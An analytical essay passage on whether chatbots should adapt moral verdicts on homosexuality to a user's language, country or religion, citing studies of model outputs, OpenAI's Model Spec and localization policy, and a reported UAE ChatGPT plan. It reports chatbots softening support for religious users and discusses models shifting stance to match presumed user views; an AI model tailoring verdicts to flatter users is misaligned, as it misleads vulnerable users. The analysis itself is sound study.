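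This standard clearly rules out telling the parent to beat the son, but it is less helpful in deciding whether homosexuality is wrong. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't mention sexual orientation, and the Arab Charter on Human Rights defines the family in terms of marriage between a man and a woman. A parent could also accept that gay people should have equal rights and still think homosexuality is wrong.

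*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether models whose values are less Western violate human rights more often. Five models answered questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of a human rights charter. The table shows the percentage of answers that violated at least one article.

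| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |

BLOOM and Qwen matched the values of WEIRD countries least. The researchers conclude that such models were 2% to 4% more likely to produce output that violates human rights, which fits the comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD model, did almost as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and slightly worse than BLOOM under all three regional documents. GPT-4 could have done better because it had better safety training rather than more Western values.

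The model judges may also have mislabeled some answers. Their labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, and the human annotators disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination. The study is therefore weak evidence that a less Western model is a greater threat to human rights, and it doesn't test what happens when one model changes its verdict in Arabic.

### The case for local fit

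A few companies, many of them American, supply chatbots to much of the world. If their chatbots urge Jordanian parents to reconsider a view that nearly all their neighbours hold, the companies are influencing moral opinion in a country whose people have no say in their decisions. Vicsek and colleagues take this concern about imperialism seriously and acknowledge that the United States has sometimes used human rights to advance its own interests.

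Governments also want models that suit their countries. OpenAI writes in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values", and that most countries can't develop the most advanced models themselves. In a January 2024 interview that Vicsek and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a model that would endorse killing gay people, but said models should be able to express some views about gay people that he personally rejects.

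There is also a practical reason for a model to use local knowledge. The parent may have to deal with grandparents, neighbours and a religious community, and advice that ignores them won't be much use. But a model can explain how to handle a hostile grandfather without agreeing with him, so using local knowledge is compatible with any of the three policies.

The argument about influence also has a weakness, because a chatbot that repeats the majority's judgment to millions of people strengthens that majority. The gay son belongs to the local culture as much as his parent does. Vicsek and colleagues object that cultural relativism, the view that each culture sets its own moral standards, often treats a culture as unanimous and overlooks the coercion and propaganda that shape it.

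### What the language reveals about the user

Fitting the verdict to the prompt language also assumes that the language reveals what the user values. For many users it doesn't:

- A gay teenager in Amman may ask the question himself, and would receive his neighbours' disapproval as advice.
- An Arabic-speaking mother in Berlin may have left partly because she disagreed with the majority at home.
- A bilingual father in Delhi could get one verdict in Hindi and another in English without having changed his mind. Bilingual people's answers do shift somewhat with the interview language, but a modest shift is not a second set of values.
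- An Arabic reply fitted to the majority would treat the sizeable minorities in Morocco and Algeria who accept homosexuality as if they didn't.

The people who ask a chatbot about homosexuality may also differ from the public as a whole. If a is the share of the public that accepts homosexuality, and accepting people are r times as likely to ask, then

accepting share of askers = ar / (ar + 1 − a)

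In Jordan, 7% of people in the Arab Barometer accepted homosexuality. If they were 10 times as likely as other people to ask a model about it, an invented figure, they would make up 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.93) = 43% of askers. Above about 13 times, they would be the majority. They could also be less likely to ask, since worried parents may ask more often than relaxed ones. Without knowing this ratio, a developer can't tell what most Arabic-speaking askers think, even with a perfect national survey.

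People also disagree widely within countries about the values they want in a chatbot's reply. Zhang and colleagues surveyed representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 everyday requests and picked one of four replies to each. Two replies reflected opposing values, a third balanced them, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people preferred each combination of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. The English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

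Some of that variation is probably chance. If the requests were split evenly between the two value dimensions, each participant made only about seven choices on each. People who picked at random among the three value-based replies would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their individual scores would typically differ from that by about 0.15. The requests also weren't about sexuality. Still, the survey doesn't support assuming that an Indian user wants a traditional answer.

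In the parent's case, the language adds little because the parent has already written "I don't believe in that". Language is more useful for practical help, such as finding a support line whose staff the parent can understand. Even then, the model may need to ask where the family lives, because an Arabic prompt doesn't show which country's laws apply. Sex between men is a crime in Saudi Arabia but not in Jordan.

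### When chatbots know the country or religion

Vicsek and colleagues studied how chatbots responded when users stated this information outright. In February 2024 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, eight hostile statements, such as that being gay is a sin or that gay people should not marry. They gave each chatbot every statement ten times alone and ten times with each of four backgrounds, for a total of 800 replies. Everything was in English, so the results show the effect of background without a change of language.

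The researchers then measured what share of the words in the replies explicitly supported LGBTQ+ people:

| Stated background | ChatGPT 3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 54% |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 53% |
| Lives in Russia | 11% | 54% |
| Conservative Muslim | 8% | 28% |
| Orthodox Christian | 8% | 28% |

Percentages can mislead here because Bard wrote longer replies when it had background information. Its replies averaged about 71 words of explicit support with no background, 47 for a conservative Muslim and 98 for someone in Saudi Arabia. Mentioning religion therefore reduced Bard's support, but mentioning a country with harsh laws did not. The researchers suggest that people often discuss a country's laws in terms of human rights, but religion in terms of cultural values.

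Neither chatbot adopted the majority's view, and explicit support for anti-LGBTQ+ opinions stayed below 2% of the words in every condition. Both chatbots partly replaced support for pro-LGBTQ+ opinions with descriptions of disagreement, mainly for religious users. They also included more of other material, such as background information.

Both systems are long out of date, but the result shows how a no-verdict policy can become a form of local fit. If a model describes the disagreement to Muslim parents but tells other parents that nothing is wrong with their son, it is not treating the two groups neutrally, because a no-verdict policy would have to apply to everyone.

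### The case for giving no verdict

A policy of giving no verdict on homosexuality, if applied the same way in every language, treats languages equally without spreading one society's view. It also respects the parent's ability to reach a conclusion. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

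OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The recommended reply explains why communities value them and mentions human rights criticisms of them. OpenAI rejects a reply recommending that modern courts replace jirgas, calling it judgmental.

A model could do something similar for the parent by describing what different religious and secular people believe. Models don't do this reliably by default. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four independent replies to everyday requests and found that only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. When they asked a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

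The main objection to neutrality is that it can fail someone in danger. A father deciding whether to throw his son out may take "many people believe this is wrong" as permission. A no-verdict policy can still avoid most of this danger, because a model can firmly tell the father not to hit his son, make him homeless or force him into treatment without taking a view on homosexuality. Models already condemned the violent husband in every language Piper tested.

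This answer works less well if the son asks whether something is wrong with him. Describing the disagreement would mean telling a frightened teenager that many people think there is. The model can state that homosexuality is not an illness, but he may be asking a moral question, and withholding reassurance could hurt him. The case for a single, supportive verdict is strongest here.

It is also hard to decide which questions deserve neutrality. OpenAI makes an exception for cases with no moral ambiguity, and gives the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. This exception is hard to apply to homosexuality, because most Jordanians and many Dutch people would see no ambiguity but would give opposite answers.

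OpenAI's rules already take a position on sex within marriage. In one example, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife. OpenAI recommends replying that it is "perfectly okay" and criticises a more reserved reply as judgmental and discouraging. Many religious couples would consider the question morally contested. In practice, ChatGPT also went beyond neutrality when it urged Piper's parent to reconsider.

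### Accidental differences and deliberate restrictions

A lower Arabic score that nobody intended is a different problem from a restriction that a company or government has chosen. The developer may not know about the unintended difference, which can affect Arabic speakers anywhere, including in Paris. A legal restriction usually depends on the user's country, so it can affect someone in Dubai who writes in English. Whoever is responsible for the restriction can tell users about it.

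Unintended differences between languages are hard to defend under any of the three policies. Even someone who wants answers to fit local views would want them to match the views of a known population, not depend on accidents of training. A deliberate restriction raises other questions, including whether the law behind it is just and whether users can see how it affects the answers.

When OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, it was already unclear how far the company would adapt ChatGPT to individual countries. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that the company had promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country".

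On February 6, 2026, the news site Semafor published *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). According to Albergotti's sources, OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told Semafor that it was for the country's government. The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions, though the details were unsettled. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

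The public in the UAE would still get the global version of ChatGPT, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI planned to tell users when a restriction applied. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and ChatGPT tells someone asking about gay rights that the request violates the law. He didn't report any such restriction in the UAE or elsewhere. Under a law like that, the reply to the parent could depend on whether advice to accept a gay son counts as promotion.

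### What OpenAI's rules require

On the day of the Semafor report, OpenAI published its policy on localization, meaning the adaptation of a model to a particular country. The policy allows localization to change the language or tone of consumer products such as ChatGPT, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to remove content, the company must tell users in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any information it adds.

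These rules clearly prohibit a model from calling homosexuality an illness when an Arabic-speaking parent asks but not when an English-speaking one does. They are less clear about whether it may give a lower rating or a less favorable judgment in one language, because two replies can contain the same facts and judge them differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also tells models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user, which may help here. That rule concerns opinions that users state, but a model that becomes stricter because an Arabic prompt suggests a conservative user would seem to violate its spirit.

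The October 2025 version of the rules left other gaps. Localization could override only "guidelines", the principles to which OpenAI gives the least authority, but the principle that no topic is off limits was a guideline. A localized version that avoided discussing homosexuality might therefore have complied with the localization rule, even if no law required it to avoid the subject.

The commitments on localization and disclosure also covered only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI encouraged outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, but didn't require them to. A version for government staff might fall outside the commitments, depending on how OpenAI supplies it. Outside developers can also tell a model to argue for one side of a controversy, and users may not know. The developer of an Arabic advice app could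 tell it to give the local majority's verdict, within OpenAI's other limits.

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on August 18, 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes about relationships with teenagers, false premises and the limits of models' abilities, among others, but none about localization.

Written rules also don't guarantee consistent behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully follow it. A notice about removed content wouldn't reveal an unintended change of verdict between languages, because nothing would be missing from the reply.
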